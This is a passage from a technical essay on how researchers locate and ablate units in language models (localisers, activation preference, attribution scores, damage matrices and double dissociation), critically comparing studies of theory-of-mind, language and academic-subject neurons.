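How much such a result should count depends on how often it would occur by chance. Suppose a selective loss of a given size appears in 80% of networks that have a specialised component and in 2% of those that do not. Observing that loss multiplies the odds that a network has the component by 40. Someone who initially thought a component was 30% likely should now be about 94% confident. Even someone who started at 5% because they strongly prefer simple theories should now be about 68% confident.

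A researcher can measure what the candidate neurons add on belief questions by ablating them, while keeping normal values for the order markers that Prakash and colleagues traced, and comparing the model's preference for the right answer before and after. Questions about who owns which car can serve as the comparison because they need the same tagging and fetching. If the preference falls only on the belief questions, the candidate adds something that the general mechanism does not, though the loss still has to reach $\alpha$ for the candidate to count as a dedicated component. If the preference falls equally on both, the candidate is probably part of the general mechanism, or of something else that both kinds of question need.

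## Finding the units to remove

An ablation gives evidence only about the units it removes. Suppose that 500 of Mistral-7B's MLP neurons formed a component dedicated to other minds. A researcher who removed 0.1% of the neurons at random would remove, on average, one of the 500 in every two attempts, so finding no damage would be almost no evidence that the component was absent. The researcher has to rank the neurons by a score that puts the component near the top, and if the ranking fails to do that, a null result is still weak evidence.

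Localisers and activation preference rank units by how they respond to different inputs, while attribution scores rank them by their estimated effect on the model's answer. The two kinds of ranking can select very different units in the same model.

### Localisers

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same contrast on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every transformer block. Each number in the stream at each depth counted as one unit, so Llama-3-8B, with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per token, has 131,072 units. For each unit they computed Welch's $t$:

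$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_P - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_P$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's mean activations on the target and control stimuli, $s_P$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. The units with the highest $t$ are the candidates for removal.

A unit gets a high $t$ if its responses to the two kinds of stimuli differ consistently, even if the difference is tiny. With ten stimuli of each kind, a unit that averages 5 on one kind and 4 on the other, with a standard deviation of 2, has a $t$ of 1.1. A unit that averages 0.5 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has a $t$ of 4.5. The $t$ doesn't depend on whether later layers use the unit.

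The ranking worked well for language. In ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks (a standardised effect of 0.8), while removing the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). With its top 1% of units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", whereas with random units removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

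These units are necessary for language, but they are not a dedicated component. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives every task in words, so without these units it cannot interpret its input and fails at every task. People with damage to their language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people.

The same researchers also tried two other localisers from brain imaging. To find theory-of-mind units, they contrasted ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. To find units for demanding reasoning, they contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. They found specialised units for theory of mind in four of ten models and for reasoning in three of ten. They tested each ability with a single benchmark, on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

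Ten stories of each kind are enough to locate the theory-of-mind regions in a human brain, but they may be too few for a model. Selecting the top 1% of 131,072 units always yields 1,311 units, even if no unit really distinguishes the two kinds of story. In that case, about that many would still reach a $t$ of 2.55 by chance.

Jamaa and colleagues used the same twenty stories with 11 language models and tested the models on 1,559 questions from three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Their five vision-language models took only two visual mathematics tests. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units, which they drew 15 times for each model, and from zeroing a "bottom" 1%. Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the controls on any of the three benchmarks. Removing the units selected with the arithmetic localiser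 did more harm on all three.

The bottom units are a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but they selected the units with the lowest $t$, and a $t$ of −5 means a strong preference for the photograph stories. Units like that could easily matter for understanding a story. For the arithmetic localiser, the bottom units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, so it is not very surprising that removing them hurt mathematics more than removing the top units did. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and it also showed no significant effect for theory of mind.

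The arithmetic localiser had 100 problems of each kind, so its ranking of units was probably more reliable. It may also have selected units that many tasks need. Either could explain why removing the units it selected did more harm to theory of mind, and neither would show that the models lack a component for theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stories were too few and too narrow, and that measuring the output of a whole block may be too coarse.

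### Better contrasts

Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed several of these problems. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 localiser items about beliefs and desires, intended meaning, economic games and moral responsibility, modelled on materials from brain imaging studies. Some control questions closely match the target questions. In one item, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money Ben now has. Because both questions are about the same story, a unit that merely responds to stories about people would not distinguish them.

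They kept only the units whose responses differed significantly after a correction for the number of tests, up to 1% of the model. As a control, they used an equal number of units with a $t$ close to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units. They measured activations at the last token before the answer, whereas Jamaa and colleagues averaged them over the whole prompt.

Across 20 models, zeroing the selected units reduced theory-of-mind performance slightly more than zeroing the control units. The regression estimate of the difference was 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.11. If the estimate is on the usual log-odds scale, it amounts to a little over one percentage point for a model with 70% accuracy.

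The extra damage came mainly from three of the eight sets of units tested, two selected with the belief stories and one with the economic games. The units selected with the moral stories distinguished new target items from new controls in at least nine of ten repetitions, but removing them did not do credibly more damage than removing the control units.

The selected units also don't seem to be dedicated to reasoning about other minds. Removing them harmed entity tracking, which means following which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. This fits the tagging and fetching mechanism that Prakash and colleagues traced, which would serve both tasks.

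### Activation preference

A localiser compares a target with one or more controls. Activation preference compares a unit's activity across several domains at once. A common version is LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find neurons for particular languages. It measures how often a neuron is active on text in each language, divides these rates by their sum to get shares $p_\ell$, and computes their entropy:

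$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

LAPE selects neurons with low entropy. A neuron that is active on 60% of Vietnamese tokens and 3% of English and Chinese ones has an entropy of 0.37, compared with 1.10 for a neuron that is equally active in all three languages. Armstrong and colleagues similarly looked for neurons whose activity came mostly from one academic subject.

A search for neurons that are active in only one domain will overlook a neuron that is active in every domain but decisive in only one. It can also select a neuron that is active only on Vietnamese text but has no effect on the output.

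*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared this ranking with one based on relevance, removing equal numbers of neurons from the same model, Llama-2-7B. The relevance method works backwards from the model's output, dividing the credit for it among the neurons in each layer. Le and Li then looked for neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis is high when a few inputs account for most of a neuron's relevance. They set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the model on a multiple-choice benchmark in each language.

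| Ranking | Loss in English when removing English neurons | Loss in Chinese when removing Chinese neurons | Loss in Vietnamese when removing Vietnamese neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation preference | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Random | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Relevance | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14.9 |

The losses are in percentage points, and the negative value is a small gain. In all three languages, removing the neurons with an activation preference for a language reduced performance in that language less than removing random neurons did. This may be because a random set includes neurons that are active on all kinds of text. A researcher who had selected neurons only by activation preference might have concluded that Llama-2-7B has no neurons that are especially important for Vietnamese.

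The relevance ranking also failed for Chinese, although Le and Li write that it beat the random baseline in every setting. Removing the Chinese neurons reduced Chinese performance about half as much as removing random ones, and reduced Vietnamese performance more than Chinese. The test could detect little damage, because the intact model scored only 34.7% on the Chinese benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. The choice of kurtosis could also matter, because it favours neurons that contribute occasionally over those that contribute steadily. A neuron that contributes strongly to one Chinese sentence in a hundred and nothing to the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that contributes almost equally to every sentence could have a kurtosis of 3.

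Even the Vietnamese neurons were not dedicated to Vietnamese, since removing them lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points. Le and Li therefore call them selective but not exclusive.

Activation preference sometimes works. When Armstrong and colleagues removed neurons that preferred one language, in different models and with a different measure of damage, the harm was highly selective. But the method can miss neurons that matter, so their null result for academic subjects would be stronger if a ranking based on the model's output led to the same conclusion.

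### Attribution scores

A neuron's attribution score is its change in activation between two versions of a problem, multiplied by its effect on the answer. In a subject-verb task used by Han and colleagues, one version begins "The keys on the table" and the other "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key", but a neuron scores highly only if the difference also affects the choice between "are" and "is".

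Attribution therefore leaves out neurons that only detect a topic, but it can also miss neurons that matter. An example with three hypothetical neurons illustrates this. It uses two versions of a false-belief question, one with the answer "basket" and the other with the answer "drawer", and a control question about a photograph.

| What the neuron does | Activation on the two belief versions | Activation on the photograph question | Effect of one unit of activation on the answer | Localiser difference | Size of attribution score | Loss on the first belief version if zeroed |
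|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the topic | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries the answer | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Switches on belief tracking | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The localiser ranks the topic detector first, although removing it has no effect. Attribution finds only the neuron that carries the answer, which is also active on photographs and may not be specialised. Of the three neurons, only the one that switches on belief tracking is both necessary for belief questions and inactive on the control. Attribution gives it a score of zero because its activation is the same in both versions of a belief question. A study that compares only pairs of belief questions could therefore miss an entire component like this.

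Scores also depend on the token position at which a researcher measures activations. Han and colleagues computed theirs at the last token before the answer. If a neuron contributes earlier, for example when a character leaves the room, and is inactive by the end of the prompt, it gets a low score. Attribution can also miss a neuron with a backup, as Chen and colleagues showed for OR gates.

In the six models Han and colleagues studied, the top 0.1% of neurons for a task numbered between 1,311 and 2,523. During testing, the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of each problem. The test task was always different from the one used to select the neurons, so a large effect could not simply come from neurons tuned to the test questions.

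On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. But formal reasoning dominates the first average because it accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
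| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social reasoning shows the smallest loss, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the other domains. Han and colleagues tested each difference by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks many times. The difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points had a $p$-value of 0.074. The difference between 7.9 points and the 3.7 points that social tasks lost when neurons from other domains were removed had a $p$-value of 0.146. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, but the corresponding differences for the other three domains all were.

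### Does the overlap show a component?

The 12.9% average overlap between tasks in the same domain is harder to interpret than the ablations. Hanna and colleagues used the same measure to compare circuits. Two sets of 1,311 neurons with a 12.9% overlap share about 300 neurons, so more than three-quarters of each task's neurons are not shared. At 3.0%, the average for tasks in different domains, they share about 76. Two random sets of this size from the same model would share one or two.

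Tasks in one domain therefore share many more neurons than tasks in different domains, but even tasks in different domains share far more than chance would predict. The contrast also depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap between them, but when they kept the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times. They take this to mean that the most important neurons are also the most specialised, and they note that larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons.

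A dedicated component for social reasoning would have to matter for social tasks in general. The main experiment removed one task's neurons at a time, so it did not test whether the neurons shared by many social tasks form such a component. Removing only the shared neurons might do less damage to non-social tasks, or it might impair social tasks too little for those neurons to count as a dedicated component.

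The overlap could also come from shared vocabulary. The physical problems mention objects and materials, while the social ones mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to emotion words could appear in several social tasks without contributing to social reasoning. Han and colleagues offer two replies.

They first point to GPT-2. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a social problem, so it got only 9% of the pairs right, where independent guesses would get 25%. Its neurons did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the method and the prompts do not produce the four domains by themselves. However, the larger models probably also represent word meanings in much more detail than GPT-2 does, so they could still be grouping the tasks by topic.

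Their other reply addresses the topic of the prompts more directly. They grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using several measures, and checked how well the groups matched the four domains. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, 0.36 with average word meanings, 0.12 with shared vocabulary and 0.04 with the input embeddings of one of the tested models.

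In a regression, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for any one of these measures. The remaining association between domain and shared neurons was much weaker when controlling for the sentence measure (0.14) than for any of the others (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning probably accounts for some of the overlap.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Three of the nine social tasks ask for an emotion, such as "joyful" or "proud", so scores at the last token could easily pick out neurons that help write emotion words. Han and colleagues have some evidence against this kind of explanation in arithmetic, where problems written in numerals and problems written in words used many of the same neurons. For the social tasks, a researcher could check by labelling the possible answers A and B in every domain, so that the answer words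 are the same, and then ranking the neurons again.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues used a localiser and found no theory-of-mind component, while Han and colleagues used attribution and found social neurons. The studies also differ in almost every other respect, so the choice of method may not explain their different results.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
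|---|---|---|
| Score | Welch's $t$ | Attribution |
| Contrast | Belief stories and photograph stories | Two versions of a problem with different answers |
| Material for ranking | 10 stories of each kind | 204 to 2,000 pairs for each social task |
| Units | Numbers in the residual stream after each block | MLP neurons |
| Tokens measured | Average over the prompt | Last token before the answer |
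| Share removed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Replacement | Zero | Value from the alternative version |
| Comparison | Random units and units with the lowest $t$ | Damage to tasks in other domains |
| Test | False-belief questions | Emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms |
| Questions used | Whether or not the intact model answers correctly | Only those the intact model answers correctly in both versions |
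| Form of answer | A letter that the model generates | The more probable of the candidate answers |
| Language models | 11, from 3 to 72 billion parameters | 6, from 24 to 123 billion parameters |

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason. Four of the six models that Han and colleagues used were among the 11: Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-70B and the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no credible difference in effect between small, medium and large models.

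The share of units removed doesn't explain much by itself either. When Han and colleagues removed the top 1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy still fell by 29.0 points within a domain, compared with 6.2 points outside it.

The replacement value matters more. In the same model, setting one social task's neurons to their values from the alternative version lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 5.6 points, but setting them to zero lowered it by only 1.5 points. The loss outside the domain was 1.5 points with the alternative values and 0.6 with zeros. Values from the alternative version push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas zeros mostly remove information. Jamaa and colleagues used zeros, and with only 11 models they could easily have missed an effect of 1.5 points.

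The choice of units could also matter. Setting one number in the residual stream to zero erases what every earlier block has added to it, whereas removing an MLP neuron takes away only what that neuron adds. Information about beliefs probably lies along directions that involve many residual-stream numbers, so removing individual numbers may damage several signals at once without isolating any of them, as in the earlier example with two neurons.

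The studies also tested different abilities. Only one of the nine social tasks in the attribution study is about what someone believes, and it does not use the classic false-belief story. In one example, Ali sees a candle in a bakery, and the model has to decide whether he believes or doubts that the candle is there. The studies could both be right, because a model could have neurons that matter for judging emotions and social norms but none specialised for false beliefs.

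The two studies also made different comparisons. Jamaa and colleagues tested whether the selected units matter more for theory of mind than random units do, while Han and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons matter more for social tasks than for other tasks. A set of neurons could pass either test and fail the other.

Le and Li changed only the ranking of units in their work on languages, but none of these experiments did so for theory of mind. A researcher could do this by ranking the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. One ranking would come from a localiser with several hundred belief and photograph stories, and the other from attribution scores on pairs of false-belief questions. The researcher would take equal numbers of neurons from each list, replace their activations once with zeros and once with values from the alternative version, and test the model on the same new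 questions about beliefs and photographs each time. If the attribution list did more selective damage with both replacements, the ranking would explain at least part of the disagreement. If it did so only with values from the alternative version, its advantage would depend on the replacement.

To support a claim of absence, the researcher should also remove every unit on either list at the same time. In the example with three neurons, the localiser missed the one that carries the answer and attribution missed the one that switches on belief tracking, so removing the units on only one list would have left an important neuron in place.

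## Reading the damage after removal

After choosing a set of units for each domain, a researcher removes each set in turn and tests the network on every domain. The results form a damage matrix, with one row for each set removed and one column for each domain tested. If each set matters only to its own domain, the large drops in performance lie on the diagonal.

### Building a damage matrix

The table below shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a hypothetical network after a researcher removes 500 neurons, either from one of three lists or at random.

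| Neurons removed | Beliefs | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Random | 76 | 58 | 89 |
| Belief list | 61 | 55 | 88 |
| Arithmetic list | 75 | 28 | 88 |
| Grammar list | 70 | 50 | 69 |

Compared with the intact network, removing the belief neurons costs 19 points on beliefs and 15 on arithmetic, so these neurons seem to serve both domains. But random removal already costs 12 points on arithmetic, perhaps because a calculation with several steps fails if any one step goes wrong. The researcher therefore subtracts the effect of random removal:

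$$D_{ij} = A_j(\text{random set removed}) - A_j(S_i \text{ removed})$$

where $A_j$ is accuracy on domain $j$ and $S_i$ is the set chosen for domain $i$.

| Neurons removed | Beliefs | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief list | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic list | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Grammar list | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The diagonal entries average 21.7 points and the others average 3.3. Removing the belief neurons lowers the arithmetic score by 15 points before the subtraction and by 3 after it, so whether these neurons count as a dedicated component can depend on the subtraction. It is best to report the matrices from both before and after the subtraction.

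The reason for a random control goes back to experiments on rats. Karl Lashley found in 1930 that rats could no longer run a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simple maze after losing up to half (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Hans-Lukas Teuber suggested in 1955 that a large lesion might have a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that depends on its size. In a network, removing the same number of units at random estimates the general effect.

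A single random set gives a poor estimate because some sets do more harm than others. If the harm from random sets has a standard deviation of 4 points, one set will often be off by that much, while the average of 20 sets has a standard error of about 0.9. Using 20 sets also shows how much selective damage arises by chance. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) recommend repeating any random lesion for this reason in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. They damaged each of their trained networks ten times at every level of severity.

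An unlucky draw of the random set can distort the ratio of own-domain harm to other-domain harm more than the difference between them, so the difference is a safer summary of the matrix. Suppose that removing a set does 10 points more harm to its own domain than removing a typical random set does, and 5 points more harm to other domains. If the one random set in the experiment is 4 points more harmful than usual in every domain, the net losses are 6 and 1, a ratio of 6 to 1. If it is 4 points less harmful, they are 14 and 9, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The difference is 5 points in both cases.

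The domains should also be about equally difficult for the intact network. If the arithmetic questions are hard and the grammar questions easy, removing neurons that serve both may lower accuracy only on arithmetic. Equal accuracy isn't enough to prevent this, because a network can answer 90% of both sets correctly but score the correct answers above the alternatives by a much larger margin in one set. Comparing entries within a column avoids the problem because they all come from the same questions. But removing a dedicated component must also do little harm in other domains, and checking that requires comparing entries along a row.

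### Academic subjects and languages

Armstrong and colleagues built damage matrices for four groups of academic subjects and for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The subject groups were quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. To rank the neurons, they calculated what share of each neuron's activity came from each domain:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

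Here $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activation over all tokens in domain $d$. With four domains, a neuron without a preference has a share of 0.25 in each. To pass the 60% threshold, a neuron must be 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is on average in the other three.

The researchers set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because removing them harms everything. For each domain, they then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share (9,175 neurons in Mistral-7B) and subtracted the effect of zeroing a random 2%.

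| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Measure of damage | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood, in nats |
| Mean on the diagonal | 0.121 to 0.181 | 1.82 to 3.37 |
| Mean off the diagonal | 0.031 to 0.076 | −0.060 to 0.006 |

The ranges cover the three models. For languages and code, almost all the damage lies on the diagonal. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral-7B's Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats more than random removal did, making the typical probability of the correct next token more than 5,000 times lower. The same removal raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats, which lowered that probability by about 1%.

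Armstrong and colleagues repeated the removals with between 0.5% and 20% of the neurons. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, removing just 0.5% did about two-thirds of the maximum damage. The paper's figures for removing 2% across languages are inconsistent. The introduction gives about 94% of the maximum damage, while the results section gives an average of 72%.

The sets for different languages shared almost no neurons, but neither did the sets for different subjects. This ranking nearly guarantees a small overlap, since a neuron with a very high share in one domain must have low shares in the others. The evidence for separate language components therefore comes from the damage after removal, not from the small overlap.

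### Is the subject matrix flat?

Armstrong and colleagues call the subject matrices flat and report that the diagonal mean was at most 2.4 times the off-diagonal mean in every model. But by their own averages, the model with an off-diagonal mean of 0.031 had a diagonal mean of at least 0.121, which is 3.9 times as large. Dividing the highest diagonal mean by the highest off-diagonal mean gives the figure of 2.4.

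The paper gives these losses in "accuracy points", which most likely means fractions, so that 0.121 is 12.1 percentage points. If it meant percentage points, the average loss would be less than one question per subject, and the researchers would have little reason to call the removals disruptive. On the first reading, the models lost 12 to 18 percentage points on the subject whose neurons were removed and 3 to 8 points on the others. The gap between the two is at least 4.5 points in every model and doesn't depend on which random set the researchers drew. It is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the subject results did not differ from random removal at any size.

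Han and colleagues took a similar gap, 7.9 versus 2.0 points, as a sign of specialised social neurons, although they removed far fewer neurons and replaced their activations differently.

Much of the damage came from removing the elementary science neurons, which harmed every subject. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to shared language processing. For the other three groups, they write that the losses on and off the diagonal were similar. But if those three diagonal entries are small, the loss on elementary science itself must be very large for the diagonal mean to reach 0.121. So either some of the other subjects show selective damage or elementary science does. Elementary science also differs from the other groups in the source of its questions, which come from two separate benchmarks. If these questions were easier for the models, accuracy on them had further to fall.

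Part of the contrast between subjects and languages comes from how each was measured. A model that answers 60% of four-option subject questions correctly can lose only about 35 percentage points before it reaches chance, whereas negative log-likelihood, the measure used for languages, has no upper limit. The models' answers to the subject questions were based on the probabilities they gave to the answer letters, so the researchers could have reported the change in the correct letter's log-probability instead. That would have put the two matrices on more similar scales.

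The ratio is also a poor summary of the language results. In two of the three models, the off-diagonal mean is negative because removing neurons for other languages did slightly less harm than removing random ones. The reported ratios, from 37 to above 500, are given without the sign, so the model with the lowest ratio is actually the one where removing a language's neurons did the least harm to other languages.

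### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the same models on 150 mathematical word problems written in English. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
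| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. With 150 problems, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so the effect is probably real in all three models. Its size is less certain because there was only one random set, which changed accuracy by 5 to 8 points. In Qwen, random removal happened to raise accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues say that this makes their figures for Qwen conservative, but it inflates the loss for code, which is 17.3 points measured from the random control and 12.0 measured from the intact model.

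The code neurons looked almost perfectly dedicated in the matrix with three languages and code, but adding mathematics as a fifth column showed that they weren't dedicated to code. Any component that looks specialised could likewise turn out not to be if a researcher adds another domain.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the code neurons carry mathematical reasoning. The neurons might instead handle digits, symbols or the layout of a step-by-step solution, all of which are common in both code and worked mathematics. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing the network on copying numbers, which requires no reasoning, and on reasoning problems without numbers.

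The 10-point loss from removing Llama's Chinese neurons is only about twice its standard error. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned more mathematics from Chinese text than the other models did, but they did not examine the training data, so the loss could plausibly be due to chance.

### What the null result supports

The ranking made it harder for a subject neuron than for a language neuron to pass the 60% threshold. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on medical terms and 1 on everything else. If a tenth of the tokens in biomedical questions are medical terms and the other subjects have none, its average activity is 1.9 on biomedicine and 1 on each of the other groups, so its share is 0.39 and it fails. A neuron with an activation of 10 on Chinese tokens and 1 on other tokens would pass with a share of 0.77, because nearly every token in Chinese text is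 Chinese.

Overlap between the subject groups could also hide neurons, because both the biomedical and the elementary science questions include biology. A neuron that was equally active on those two groups and inactive on the other two would have a share of 0.5 in each of the first two and also fail.

The ranking also left out activity that occurs when a model processes the possible answers. Armstrong and colleagues recorded activations on the questions alone because, in a pilot experiment, activations on full multiple-choice prompts had grouped by answer letter instead of subject. This precaution was sensible, but a neuron that contributes only when the prompt includes the options could not have ranked highly. The researchers acknowledge that gradients or relevance scores might find other neurons that matter.

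The null result supports a narrower claim. In three instruction-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, average activity does not pick out neurons for these four broad subject groups as it does for Chinese, Spanish or code. Removing the neurons that come closest does not damage one subject group almost exclusively, the way the same procedure damages one language. This is good evidence against a subject component as distinct as the language components. It does not rule out a set of neurons whose removal does 15 points of harm in one subject and 3 in the others.

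Armstrong and colleagues go further, claiming that dedicated neurons form "where and only where" the training data consists of separate kinds of tokens, but they did not test this by training models on different data. Han and colleagues' results count against the claim, because they found partly separate neurons for physical and social reasoning in English text. Han and colleagues' models were also much larger. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, removing language neurons did more damage in the larger models, but each model came from a different family, so size may not be the reason.

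### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists had to interpret selective damage long before researchers ablated language models. Patients with damage to Broca's area could understand language fairly well but could not speak, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area could speak but understood little. Medler and colleagues (2005) call this a classic double dissociation.

A dissociation in only one direction is weaker evidence for separate components than a dissociation in both. A person with an injured knee may be able to walk but not run because running demands more of the knee, not because walking and running use different knees. This explanation fails if another patient can run but not walk. A damage matrix contains a double dissociation when removing the belief neurons harms beliefs but not arithmetic, and removing the arithmetic neurons harms arithmetic but not beliefs.

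Even then, the two tasks may rely on a single system, as Tim Shallice showed with an argument that Davies sets out. In a hypothetical system that performs both tasks, accuracy on task I holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses, while accuracy on task II falls steadily.

| Damage to the system | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Modest (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| Severe (patient B) | 10 | 30 |

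Different amounts of damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. For example, patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, but B is worse than A on both tasks. If more damage never improves performance, damage to a single system cannot make A better than B on one task and B better than A on the other. Davies therefore recommends comparing the two patients on the same task, which in a damage matrix means comparing the entries in a column. In the hypothetical matrix above, the largest loss in every column is on the diagonal, so differences in severity alone cannot explain the pattern.

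### Dissociations without separate modules

Comparing patients on the same task rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that learned to read 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. One set of connections activated a word's meaning from its letters, and a second set, arranged in a loop, corrected errors in that meaning. Concrete and abstract words used both sets. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the loop could correct their errors more effectively, while abstract words depended more on the connections from the letters.

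Plaut's network reads abstract and concrete words without a separate system for each. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letters severely impaired abstract words and mostly spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections into the correcting loop did more harm to concrete words. Patients show the same contrast. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one who could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. A neuropsychologist might infer separate systems from this contrast, which would be wrong for Plaut's network.

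Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mainly about whether to call the two sets of connections modules. He also warns that small networks can produce misleading dissociations. In his simulations, networks with few hidden units often lost performance in one category or the other because a single unit had a large influence on the output. With more hidden units, the double dissociations disappeared, and the networks always lost irregular items before regular ones of the same frequency. Avoiding these effects could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly needed.

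Language models have far more units than Bullinaria's networks, but a task may still depend heavily on one or two, as Ahmad and colleagues found for true-or-false verdicts.

A more recent simulation partly supports Plaut. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) used a network without the hidden and correcting layers, leaving only letters, meanings and the connections between and within them. They trained ten networks on 80 words, then cut random connections in ten copies of each. Cutting connections between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more. Cutting connections among the meanings almost always harmed concrete words more.

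Malharin and colleagues count the results for the letter connections as a double dissociation, but their criterion is lenient. A copy could count even if the two kinds of word differed only slightly, and among 100 copies some will fall on each side by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make the related argument that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the two tails of a bell curve of lesion outcomes. For instance, if the difference in harm between two domains has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, about 2.5% of random lesions will harm the first domain by at least 8 points more, and another 2.5% will do the reverse. A researcher who tries 1,000 random sets of neurons will therefore find about 25 of each. Retesting the selected sets on new questions helps show which differences are more than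 sampling error, but a difference that remains may still reflect unequal reliance on a shared mechanism.

McClelland and Lupyan (2002), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tenses of English verbs and produced opposite deficits by changing how it learned. Without impairment, the network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right and 22% of irregular ones. When they hid the regular ending in 60% of the examples it learned from, it got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones. McClelland and Lupyan don't claim that either condition is a realistic model of a child. Their result is more relevant to comparisons between separately trained models than to ablations of one model.

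Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, uses food allergies as an example. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet both foods are digested by the same system, apart from a few chemical details. A double dissociation can therefore occur between two tasks that share almost everything. This counts against inferring two separate systems, but not against inferring a dedicated component, because a small part that matters for only one task would be a dedicated component.

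His argument from back-up strategies is a bigger problem for anyone looking for dedicated components. People normally stand and use their right hand to write on a blackboard or pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the other but can't write, while someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The hand then appears to be dedicated to writing and the legs to picking fruit, although people normally use both for each task. Ablating a neural network could mislead in the same way if other units can replace the ablated ones on arithmetic but not on belief questions. Holding those other units at their normal activations would reveal that the ablated units contribute to both.

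### The kind of damage matters

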